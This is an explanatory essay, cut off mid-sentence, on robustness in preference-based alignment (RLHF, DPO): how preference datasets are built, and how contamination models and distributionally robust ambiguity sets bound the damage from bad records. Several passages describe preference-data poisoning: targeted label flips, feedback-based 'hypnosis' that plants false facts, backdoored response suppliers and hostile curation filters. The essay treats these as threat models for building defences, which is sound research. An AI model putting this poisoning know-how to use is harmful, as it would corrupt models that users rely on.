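# Which parts of preference data a robust alignment method should distrust

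## How a preference record is made and where it can go wrong

Developers use preference data to teach a language model how people want it to behave. Each preference record contains a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person or another model preferred. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these records and train the model on them once it can write fluent text, usually to make it more helpful, more accurate or less willing to assist with harm. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although many of the judges are now models and some versions don't use reinforcement learning.

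A training method that treats every preference record as correct also learns any errors the records contain. A robust method assumes that some of the data is wrong, and this assumption has to be specific, because a guarantee against one kind of damage can be worthless against another. Knowing how a record is made, and who is involved, helps make the assumption specific.

### One record, from prompt to file

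Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle, and the question ends up in WildChat, a large public log of conversations with chatbots. A developer takes the question from the log, and a model writes two responses, one recommending vinegar and the other steel wool. An annotator reads both and picks the one recommending vinegar. A curator checks the record against some rules and keeps it.

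Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the first three steps as a product of probabilities. With x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the responses and z for the label (1 if the first response wins, 0 if the second does), it reads

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, z) = \mu(x)\;\pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x)\;p(z \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

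Here μ is the prompt distribution, π is the response generator, and p is the label probability. The factor π appears twice because each record has two responses. Adding a curator, which this formula leaves out, means multiplying the product by the probability of keeping a record with those contents, then rescaling so that everything sums to one. Since that probability can depend on the prompt, the responses and the label together, a curator can shift the distribution of all three without editing any record.

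In practice, different people control each factor. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA built a dataset with human labels. Chatbot users wrote the prompts, which the team sampled from WildChat and a similar collection, ShareGPT, to keep a spread of languages, topics and difficulty. Seventeen models wrote the responses, with two different models answering each prompt. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, and three to five of them rated each pair. The team then discarded any record that an annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining record, it kept the three ratings that agreed best, and discarded the record if those three lay more than two points apart. This left 40,476 records.

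The frontier companies disclose much less, but at Anthropic, too, part of the labelling happens outside the company. ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues companies' policy clauses, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which mentions workers from external "data work platforms" who do preference selection.

Other pipelines have no human annotator. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a set of about 260,000 records. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 of them in which a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the winning response and a very small one from the same family (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the losing one. The larger model's response won by rule, without anyone comparing the two texts. For most of the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged responses from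 a pool of 23 open models.

Neither pipeline fits the product exactly, because the product has a single generator for both responses, and in these datasets two different models write them. In the half of the Olmo data where the bigger model's response is labeled as preferred, the label factor mostly merges into the response factor, so trusting the label means trusting that the bigger model did better on that particular prompt.

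### From records to a trained model

Training needs some account of how labels relate to quality, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each response has a numerical reward r, and the chance that it wins depends only on the difference:

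$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

An annotator who behaves exactly as the model assumes is equally likely to pick either of two responses with equal rewards. If the rewards differ by 1.5, the annotator picks the better response 82% of the time and the worse one 18% of the time. So a label that favors the worse response doesn't prove that the annotator was careless, let alone that someone attacked the data.

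A reward model is a network that learns r from the records. Developers usually take the language model itself, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it to minimise the average of

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of itself. A parameter β sets the strength of the penalty.

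Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The best possible outcome of that penalised training has a known form. The trained model's probability for a response is the reference model's probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

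The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

Here Δ(y) is the first logarithm in the reward formula above. It measures how much training has raised the log-probability of response y over its value in the reference model.

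In the kettle example, let β be 0.1, and suppose that, relative to the reference model, training has raised the log-probability of the vinegar response by 5 and lowered that of the steel wool response by 10. The margin in favour of vinegar is 0.1 × (5 + 10) = 1.5. If the label is right, the loss is −log σ(1.5), or 0.20. If somebody reversed the label, the loss is −log σ(−1.5), or 1.70.

The effect on training is worse than the raw losses suggest. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each record by how badly the model currently orders the pair, relative to the label. At a margin of 1.5, the correct record gets a weight of σ(−1.5), about 0.18, and the reversed one gets 0.82, so the reversed record pushes the model about four and a half times as hard, in the wrong direction. At a margin of 4, the ratio is 55. The formula does not distinguish a false label from a true one that the model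 has yet to learn, and a reversed label gets more weight the better the model already handles the pair.

The discussion so far assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Fang and colleagues point out that this model cannot represent cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when preferences don't fit the model, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to them, with each pair of responses weighted by how often the data compares it. A different mix of prompts or responses then yields a different reward, even if every label is honest. When preferences do fit the model, and the learner is flexible enough and has enough data, changing how often each comparison appears does not change the learned reward, at least for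 pairs that the data still covers.

### Five questions for a threat assumption

Any claim that a method is robust rests on answers to five questions, whether or not its inventors spell them out.

1. Which factor may change: the prompts, the responses, the labels, the selection, or several at once?
2. How much of it may change? The answer could be a share of the records or a distance between distributions.
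3. Does the change come before training, as damage to the data, or after it, as a difference between the data and the users whom the model eventually serves?
4. What has the adversary seen? Chance has seen nothing. An annotator sees the records on their own screen, while an intruder with the finished file can read all of it before choosing what to alter.
5. Does the adversary have a goal? Someone who wants one false belief in the model will pick different records from someone who wants the model to get worse in general, and a tired annotator isn't picking at all.

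Security researchers already ask most of these questions. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts them by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. Its list of capabilities includes a "label limit", for attackers who can insert training items but can't control their labels. The taxonomy has no separate heading for the amount of damage, although statisticians have built theories around it.

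Each factor can go wrong through honest work and through malice, and the two often look alike in the file.

Labels are the most obvious part of a preference record to distrust. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored five open DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, it agreed with the recorded choice for only 70–80% of the records. Some of the disagreement comes from the reward model's own errors (though a second one gave similar results) and from pairs so similar that either answer would do, but the result does suggest that honest label noise is substantial. Labels can also differ by contractor. In the HelpSteer3 data, ratings from Scale AI's annotators cluster around a clear "better", while those from Translated's cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect the contractors' training, though easier prompts could also explain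 it. Labels can also be corrupted deliberately. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset, but who chooses which ones to flip.

When nobody is trying to manipulate the data, the problem with prompts is usually an unbalanced mix. According to Djuhera and colleagues, requests for information make up 51% of the original HelpSteer dataset and 37% of another, ORPO, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning make up 2–6% each. The mix also reflects users' tastes. When the Olmo team assembled 57,819 general prompts for a later stage of training, one fictional character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times. Adding more of what seems to be lacking may not help, since extra coding prompts in the preference data lowered Olmo 3's scores on coding tests. Users can also manipulate the data deliberately. In *LLM Hypnosis*,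 Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) consider an ordinary user of a chatbot whose maker trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The user chooses the prompt and the feedback, but the model always writes the response. A few hundred such interactions in the training data could make a model assert false facts.

Responses get less attention, perhaps because people don't think of them as judgements. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, sycophantic agreement (siding with the user to please them) more than doubled after DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* also compares the two main sources of pairs, and finds more sycophantic agreement after training on the big-beats-small pairs alone than on the GPT-judged pairs alone. A result from Pukdee and colleagues may explain this. When one model writes all the winners and another independently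 writes all the losers, the reward that training recovers is the log of how much likelier a response is to come from the first model than from the second. Training therefore rewards whatever the big model does more often, good or bad. For example, larger models write longer responses, and models trained on such pairs become wordy. Relabelling would not fix this if the larger model's responses really are better overall. Responses can also be a route for deliberate attacks. NIST warns of third parties who offer models with hidden flaws built in, and a pipeline that uses 23 outside models to write its responses has to trust 23 suppliers. This risk is inferred from how such pipelines work, not from a reported incident.

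Curators work last and can undo or add to anything done before them. The HelpSteer3 team dropped contested records, which removes sloppy work but also questions on which reasonable people differ. The team's agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, is partly due to that filter, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The Olmo team filtered its chat records so that the two responses differ by at most 100 tokens (word fragments). This curbs wordiness but also discards any pair where the better answer needed to be longer than that limit allows. A hostile curator could bias a dataset just by changing the filtering script to delete selected records, and every remaining record would still be genuine. An attacker who controlled the source code, a capability that NIST lists, could do the same.

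### Two ways to state what can go wrong

Contamination models come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data. They assume that most records come from the process the developer cares about, but that up to some fraction, the contamination level ε, may be bad. Versions of the model differ over what a bad record may contain and whether an adversary inspects the clean records first. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the statistician's task as correcting the contamination and recovering what the clean data would have shown. These models are attractive because they allow bad records to be arbitrarily wrong, provided there aren't too many of them.

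Ambiguity sets, which come from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), represent damage to the data as a distance between distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines an ambiguity set as a family of probability distributions consistent with the available information. In the versions relevant here, the set contains every distribution within some radius ρ of the training data. The developer then picks the model that performs best under the worst distribution in the set. Every record may be slightly wrong or slightly over-represented, as long as the overall distribution stays within that radius. Xu and colleagues use this method to prepare a model for users whose preferences differ from those of the people who labelled its data.

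Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, 100 from each of 100 annotators, and 1% of the labels are false. Every annotator may have made one mistake, one annotator may have reversed all 100 of their labels, or an intruder may have read the whole file and flipped the 100 labels that would do the most harm. All three cases have the same ε. Checking annotators one by one would probably expose the second case and miss the other two. Now suppose all 10,000 labels are correct, but only 200 of the prompts concern medicine, while a fifth of the model's eventual users ask medical questions. The model may still fail those users, even though there is no bad record to find.

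## Contamination models, in which a fraction of the records is bad

A contamination model specifies the fraction of records that may be bad, ε, and the rules for which records can be bad and in what way. The earlier dataset has 10,000 records, 100 from each of 100 annotators, with 200 prompts about medicine. If ε is 5%, about 500 of those records may be bad. How much harm they can do depends mostly on the rules, and researchers commonly use four sets of them.

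### Four ways to spend the same 5%

With random flips, each label independently has a 5% chance of being reversed, and no adversary chooses which ones. Prompts and responses don't change. The number of false labels will usually be between 455 and 545, and about 10 of them will be on medical prompts.

Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, has an adversary who picks a distribution H. The data then comes from the mixture

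$$\bar P = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_\star + \varepsilon H$$

where P⋆ is the clean distribution. H can contain anything at all, but the adversary has to choose it before the sample exists. The adversary also can't subtract from the clean distribution, as Blanchet and colleagues point out. About 190 honest medical records therefore survive, whatever H is. They may be badly outnumbered, though, because H could consist entirely of medical prompts with the worse response marked as the winner. That would put some 500 false medical records next to the 190 honest ones.

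Random flips are the special case in which H is the clean distribution with every label reversed. Each record then has a 95% chance of keeping its original label and a 5% chance of getting the opposite one.

Total-variation contamination lets the adversary remove records as well as add them. The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, and the adversary may pick any distribution within ε of the clean one. This includes every Huber mixture, since it moves at most ε of the probability. Medical records are only 2% of the data, so an adversary who can change 5% can reverse every medical label and change another 3% of the data.

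Under strong contamination, the adversary reads all 10,000 clean records before replacing up to 500 of them with anything. An intruder with the finished file can do this, looking for the 500 changes that would move the trained model most. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, call an adversary who commits before sampling oblivious and one who reads the sample first adaptive, and they show that the oblivious adversary is a special case of the adaptive one. An oblivious adversary with a 5% contamination rate may by chance end up with 520 bad records, which a hard cap of 500 would forbid, so their definition lets the adaptive adversary's total fluctuate in the same way.

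Each of these models also has a version in which only labels can change. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Huber version in which each label independently comes from a bad source with probability ε. This adversary can't concentrate on one topic, so it will control only about 10 of the 200 medical labels. A strong adversary limited to labels can reverse all 200 and 300 others.

Bad records can do far more damage when an adversary chooses which ones to corrupt than when chance does. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) studies this in linear regression, where a learner predicts an output from some inputs. If chance picks which 5% of the outputs an adversary may rewrite, the best achievable error depends on the ordinary noise in the outputs and, given enough data, not on how widely the true outputs range. If the adversary picks which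 outputs to rewrite, or may rewrite the inputs as well, the error grows with that range. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the true outputs run from −100 to 100. Leaving out constants, the average squared error is about 0.0075 in the first case and 500 in the other two. In the worst case, 95% of the inputs are zero and give the learner no information, so the adversary corrupts only the 5% that do. A preference label can't be off by 100, but an adversary can still target the records that bear on a particular question if there are only a few of them.

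### What more data can and cannot repair

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far from its value on the clean data. Suppose a developer wants to know how long annotators typically spend on a record and has 10,000 timings. One false entry of a billion seconds raises the mean by about 100,000 seconds, so the mean has a breakdown point of one record in 10,000, while the median's is one half.

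The median still moves a little. Suppose the clean timings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. If a Huber adversary adds extremely long timings that make up 5% of the total, the median rises by about 2 seconds. If a strong adversary overwrites the shortest 5% with extremely long ones, it rises by nearly 4 seconds. Ordinary sampling error in the median is about 0.4 seconds with 10,000 records and 0.04 seconds with a million. The shifts caused by the adversaries stay the same however many records the developer buys, as long as 5% of them are bad.

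This pattern is general. The minimax error is the error of the best possible method against the worst permitted adversary, and Blanchet and colleagues give its form, up to constants, as

$$M(\varepsilon) = \max\{\,M(0),\ \omega(\varepsilon)\,\}$$

M(0) is the error with clean data, which shrinks as the sample grows. The other term, ω(ε), is the largest gap between two true answers that the adversary can make look identical, and it doesn't depend on the sample size. For the mean of normal data in d dimensions, the squared error is of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger. In one dimension with ε at 5%, the two terms are equal at 400 records, and collecting more records after that barely reduces the error.

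Tukey's median reaches this limit, but it is NP-hard to compute in high dimensions. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is easy, but its squared error grows in proportion to the dimension d even when there is plenty of data. Fast algorithms whose error grows little or not at all with dimension have existed only since 2016, and they rely on assumptions about how the clean data is distributed.

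Some assumption about the clean distribution is unavoidable, because two distributions can differ in only a millionth of their mass and still have very different means if that millionth lies far enough out. Zhu and colleagues assume resilience, which means that deleting any small fraction of the clean distribution moves its mean by at most some amount ρ. Suppose two resilient distributions both lie within 5% of the contaminated one in total variation, so either could be the clean distribution. They are within 10% of each other, and deleting 10% from each can leave the same distribution. Each deletion moves a mean by at most ρ, so the two means are at most 2ρ apart. A learner who picks either candidate is therefore within 2ρ of the true mean, however extreme the bad records are.

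Labels can't take extreme values, but corrupting them can still cause error that more data won't remove, except under random flips. Suppose clean labels favour the better response 82% of the time in one kind of comparison. After 5% random flips, the observed rate is 0.95 × 82% + 0.05 × 18%, or 78.8%. A developer who knows the flip rate can undo this exactly by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.9. The correction inflates sampling error by a factor of 1.11, but that error shrinks with more data. Corrected versions of DPO build the same correction into the loss. Under the label-only Huber model, the developer doesn't know what the bad source prefers, so an observed 78.8% is consistent with any true rate from 77.7% to 82.9%, and more labels won't narrow that range. Under a strong adversary, the true rate could be anything if this kind of comparison makes up less than 5% of the data.

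### Thin coverage, and why the learner has to know ε

A language model has to choose among responses, which is harder than estimating one average. The closest well-developed theory is offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner can't try anything new and works from a fixed log of situations, actions and numerical rewards. From this log it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

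Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary read such a log and replace a fraction ε of it. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm's policy falls short of the best one by at least an amount of order dHε, where H is the number of steps in the task and d the number of features that describe a situation and an action. The factor of d, which is absent in mean estimation, arises because the adversary can concentrate all the changes on one part of the log. Suppose a one-step task has 10 possible actions, with 1,000 logged trials each and rewards between 0 and 1. An adversary who may alter 500 records can rewrite half the trials of one action and shift its average by as much as 0.5. If the same 10,000 records were split evenly among 20 or more actions, the adversary could rewrite every trial of one of them. The bound holds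 even if the adversary can change only the rewards, and even if they never see the data.

In the running example, a user who asks only about medicine is like someone who needs that one action, while the average user would hardly notice.

A method's performance therefore depends on how well the data covers what the policy needs. Under full coverage, every direction in the feature space has at least some minimum amount of data, ξ, and Zhang and colleagues' method has an error proportional to ε/ξ. Once ε exceeds ξ, this bound is uninformative, so the direction with the least data sets something like a practical breakdown point. Full coverage is a strong requirement, and a weaker one is that the data cover what some good policy would do. The method then lowers its estimate of each action's reward by a penalty that grows with √ε and with the scarcity of data, so it avoids actions whose high estimated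 reward rests on little data.

To set that penalty, the learner needs to know ε. Zhang and colleagues prove that this requirement isn't specific to their method. Their argument uses two options, such as terse and long chatbot answers. Suppose the log shows that users liked all 500 terse answers and half of the 9,500 long ones. The data could be clean and terse answers excellent, or users could have disliked every terse answer and an adversary changed all 500 records. A learner that does well whenever data is clean has to choose terse answers, so in the second case it picks a style that nobody likes over one that users like half the time. A learner that guards against 5% contamination has to choose long answers, even if terse ones are excellent.

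The developer therefore has to choose which mistake to risk, except in two cases. With full coverage, the method doesn't need ε, provided that the regression routine inside it doesn't either. A learner that can still collect data can try more terse answers.

The contamination level ε can sometimes be estimated from the data. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) fits the model and ε together under Huber contamination. The estimate is accurate when the bad records fall where the fitted model assigns almost no probability, but most reversed preference labels don't fall there. If honest annotators choose the worse response 18% of the time, a false label looks like an ordinary disagreement. At that 18% rate, one version of the paper's formula (with its power parameter set to 1) gives an estimate of 2.9% when random flips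 make up 5% of the labels, even if the true preference rates are known. This rough illustration suggests that preference data is a hard case for this approach.

### From numerical rewards to preference records

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) extended these ideas to preferences in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, which first came out in 2024 and gave the first methods of this kind with proofs. Each record holds two trajectories (sequences of situations and actions, which can stand for a prompt and a response) and a label. The attacker reads the whole dataset and may change any part of up to a fraction ε of the records. Mandal and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, call this Huber contamination, but it is strong contamination by the definitions above.

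The method first learns a reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood. It fits the model, sets aside the fraction ε of records that fit worst, refits on the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Plain DPO does nearly the opposite, giving the most weight to the records that fit worst. Because the attacker may have altered the trajectories too, the method filters and rescales the trajectory features before fitting the model.

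Trimming is guaranteed to give a learned reward close to the true one, but it doesn't find the false labels. Suppose every pair in the running example has a reward difference of 1.5, and the 500 bad records are randomly chosen records with reversed labels. About 1,710 honest labels will favour the worse response, and so will about 410 of the reversed labels. So only about a fifth of the labels that look suspicious are false.

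Mandal and colleagues apply an existing robust method, such as the one from Zhang and colleagues, to the remaining problem, which is offline reinforcement learning with some corrupted records. With full coverage, one call to that method is enough. With weaker coverage, the learned reward may be wrong in directions that the data barely covers. They then keep every reward function that explains the data nearly as well as the learned one, and use many calls to look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them. The bounds assume a large sample and rewards that are linear in known features.

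| What the clean data must cover | How the shortfall grows with ε | Value at ε = 5% | If ε falls to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction of the feature space | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.28 | falls to about an eighth |
| What the target policy does | ε^(1/4) | 0.47 | halves |
| The same, plus a bound on a second measure of coverage | √ε | 0.22 | falls to a quarter |

The values omit constants and other factors, so they show only how each bound scales. Mandal and colleagues describe the first bound as almost proportional to ε, which is true for very small ε. At 5%, though, the extra factor is 5.6, so the bound has no visible advantage over √ε. The second row also takes a lot of computation. Its number of calls grows as d⁵/ε³, which is around 800 million before constants for ten features and ε at 5%. The third row replaces the borrowed method with a new one that needs far fewer calls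 and also reports which way to adjust the reward.

All three bounds concern average reward, so a model with a backdoor that acts only on rare prompts could still satisfy them. Mandal and colleagues report preliminary simulations in a large grid world and leave tests on language models to future work.

### What has improved since

Most of the progress comes from assuming that the adversary can change less of the data. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) let a strong adversary change labels but not prompts or responses. If the data covers what the target policy does, the error grows with √ε, compared with the fourth root of ε in Mandal and colleagues' result. The algorithm is also much simpler. Zhou, Wu and Orabona acknowledge that their problem is easier.

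The analysis covers both DPO and training with a separate reward model, and limited data coverage hurts DPO more. A method that learns a reward model and then plans for the worst plausible reward needs data on only one good policy. The bound for DPO requires data on every policy the model could end up with, because DPO does not track where it is uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues also found an error in the 2024 version of Mandal and colleagues' proof. The proof omitted a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. This factor is about 7 if rewards can differ by 1.5, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. The main theorem in the 2026 revision does include a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the features. So bounds that look mild in ε can be very loose when the rewards are far apart.

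*SquareχPO* addresses label-only Huber contamination without assuming linear rewards, which describe neural networks poorly. Its main change to the training loss is a small one, replacing DPO's log loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. DPO's loss has no upper limit, and for a reversed label it is 1.70 at a margin of 1.5 and 4.02 at a margin of 4. The squared loss is 0.67 and 0.96 at the same margins and never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of any one false label. The resulting error again has a floor of order √ε, though the paper suggests that a sharper analysis could reduce it to order ε.

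Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to other settings. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, treat several agents with separate preferences under strong contamination. They get an error nearly proportional to ε with full coverage, and of order √ε for a looser goal with less coverage. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a learner that collects one comparison at a time while an adversary flips at most C labels in total. Their bound on the accumulated loss has one term that grows with the square root of the number of comparisons and another that grows with C. Per comparison, the first term shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. The second does too if C stays fixed, as when an annotator plants 500 false labels and is then fired. It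 does not shrink toward zero only if the adversary keeps flipping the same share of labels.

### Five bad annotators or 500 bad labels

In all of these analyses, the budget counts records or labels, so the bounds are the same whether 500 false labels come from five annotators who falsify everything or are scattered through the dataset. A learner who knows which annotator produced each label can do better. Statisticians call this setting learning from untrusted batches.

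Suppose that 100 annotators each label 100 comparisons of the same kind, and that an honest annotator picks the better response about 82 times, give or take 4. An adversary who can change any 500 of the 10,000 labels can lower every annotator's count by 5. This reduces the overall rate from 82% to 77% without making any one annotator's count look unusual.

If the adversary instead controls five annotators who always pick the worse response, the overall rate drops by about 4 points, but their counts are zero, so anyone who checks will remove them. To go unnoticed, they have to keep their counts within the normal spread, for example at 74 or above. Five annotators who are each 8 points low shift the overall rate by 0.4 points, a tenth of the damage. In general, the damage a hidden group can do is of order ε/√k, where k is the number of labels per annotator. Collecting more labels from each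 annotator reduces this damage, but hiring more annotators does not.

The calculation assumes that honest annotators differ only by chance, but they often differ more than that, as the two contractors' ratings in the HelpSteer3 data showed. If honest annotators' true rates vary by about 10 points, a dishonest one can go undetected at 20 points below the average, and five of them shift the result by a point. More labels per person won't help, because they don't reduce the variation among honest annotators. A strict check would also remove honest people with unusual views.

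The damage annotators can do also depends on how the developer assigns the work. If prompts go to annotators at random, five of them will together see about 10 of the 200 medical prompts, which limits what they can do to that topic. If two medical specialists label all 200, those two can corrupt the whole topic. None of this helps against an intruder who edits the finished file, since they can spread false labels across everyone's work or change the annotators' names.

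### Does guarding against the strongest adversary cover the rest?

Strong contamination includes the other three models, so a bound that holds against every strong adversary with a 5% budget also holds against a Huber adversary, and against chance, with the same budget. But the bound keeps the same floor in those easier cases, so a developer who always assumes strong contamination can end up with a weaker guarantee than necessary. If the errors are random flips at a known rate, Zhou and colleagues' unified analysis and *SquareχPO* both prove that the error can shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/√n.

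Splitting the budget usually makes more sense. Suppose that 4.9% of the labels are honest mistakes and that an intruder then alters 0.1%. Treating the whole 5% as hostile gives a floor of order √0.05, or 0.22. Correcting for the mistakes and treating only the 0.1% as hostile gives about 0.035. This is slightly above √0.001, or 0.032, because the correction multiplies every label by 1.11, including the intruder's. Zhou and colleagues find this scaling for noise that developers add on purpose to protect annotators' privacy, which has the same mathematical form as random flips. The factor grows with the flip rate and reaches 2 when 25% of labels are flipped.

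Separating honest errors from hostile ones requires knowing how honest people make mistakes. If the true flip rate is 10% and the developer corrects for 5%, a clean rate of 82% is estimated as 78.4%, and more data won't remove the error. Honest mistakes probably also cluster on hard comparisons, which a model of random flips doesn't account for. A developer who is unsure about the flip rate or the clustering has a decent reason to count some honest errors as hostile.

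Assuming a strong adversary also makes a learner ignore good evidence when the data is clean. The learner passed over the terse answers because an adversary able to corrupt 5% of the records could have faked all the evidence for them. For the same reason, it can't trust any conclusion supported by only 200 medical records, even if all 200 are correct.

A contamination model can't represent some kinds of damage, even with this adversary, because it leaves most of the records untouched. In the Olmo 3 data, one large model wrote nearly half of the winning responses. Any bad habit of that model can show up in far more than 5% of the records, and it may be too slight in each one for anyone to call the record bad.

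## Ambiguity sets, in which the distribution may move a limited distance

An ambiguity set can describe a slight fault that runs through every record, because it only limits how far the distribution as a whole may move. Distributionally robust optimization turns such a set into a training objective. With P̂ for the distribution of the training data, D for a distance and L for the loss on one record (the DPO loss, say), the developer solves

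$$\min_\theta \;\max_{P:\; D(P,\hat P)\,\le\,\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2,z)\sim P}\big[L(\theta;\,x,y_1,y_2,z)\big]$$

The inner maximum represents an imaginary adversary who picks the worst distribution for the model θ. Taking this maximum is a way to prepare for users the developer hasn't met, and it doesn't assume that an intruder has edited the finished data file.

Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Scarf's set contains every distribution with that mean and variance, including some that past data make very unlikely. In the 2010s researchers began to use neighbourhoods of the data instead, which a developer can resize by changing ρ.

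### Four distances and what each adversary can do

Let Q be the distribution at the centre of the set and P the adversary's choice. Three of the usual distances compare the two record by record:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum P\log\frac{P}{Q},\qquad \chi^2(P\|Q)=\sum\frac{(P-Q)^2}{Q},\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum|P-Q|$$

The KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence both become infinite if P gives any weight to a record that Q lacks. When Q is a finite sample, the adversary can therefore only reweight the existing records, not reverse a label or invent a prompt. They can still lower the overall rate at which the better response wins by giving more weight to the records in which an annotator picked the worse response.

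KL and chi-squared limits differ in how much weight they let an adversary put on a single record. In the running example of 10,000 records, each record starts with 0.01% of the weight. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary can raise one record to 1.3% under KL, about 130 times its original share, but only to 0.23% under chi-squared.

In a total-variation ambiguity set with a radius of 0.05, the adversary can move 5% of the weight from the records the model handles best to any others, including records nobody wrote. Total-variation contamination uses the same distance, but here the set is centred on the data, not the clean distribution.

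In a Wasserstein set, the adversary moves records and pays for every move. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. Formally, the distance is the lowest average cost of any plan that turns Q into P:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\min_{\text{plans}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[c(u,u')\big]$$

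where the plan moves record u to record u′ and c is the cost of doing so. (A common variant squares the distances before averaging and takes the root at the end.) As their survey explains, this distance still works when two distributions barely overlap, which is where KL breaks down. Preference data is a case in point. Tomorrow's users will almost never type exactly the prompts in today's file, so by KL their records are infinitely far from the sample, however similar the questions are. By a Wasserstein distance with a sensible cost, they may be close.

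A developer can use the cost function to specify which parts of a record to distrust. Suppose reversing a label costs 1 and replacing a prompt with a paraphrase costs 0.1. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary may reverse 5% of the labels or paraphrase half the prompts. Setting the cost of changing a label to infinity prevents any label from changing. If every change costs 1, the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation.

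The table shows how much an adversary can change the distribution if they use the entire radius of 0.05 on one kind of change. The figures are for the underlying population, where both labels can occur for any pair.

| Distance | A preference probability of 0.80 can fall to | A group with 10% of the mass can rise to | Can the adversary add records missing from a finite sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
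| KL | 0.665 | 21% | No |
| Chi-squared | 0.71 | 17% | No |
| Total variation | 0.75 | 15% | Yes |
| Wasserstein, if reversing a label costs 1 and moving a prompt to another group costs 0.5 | 0.75 | 20% | Yes, where the cost is finite |

The same radius allows a different amount of change under each distance, so a radius from one paper can't simply be reused in another that measures distance differently. For small changes, for example, KL divergence is about half of chi-squared divergence.

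### One radius is a budget for the whole record

If the set covers the whole record, the adversary decides which part to attack. For KL, the chain rule shows the terms of the deal:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P_x\|Q_x)}_{\text{prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{y\mid x}\|Q_{y\mid x})}_{\text{responses}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{z\mid x,y}\|Q_{z\mid x,y})}_{\text{labels}}$$

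Here y stands for the pair of responses. The three terms may add up to at most ρ, and the adversary can divide ρ among them in any way.

Take ρ = 0.05 again, and suppose that annotators prefer the better response 80% of the time in every comparison. If the adversary spends everything on labels and spreads it evenly, that 0.80 falls to p, where

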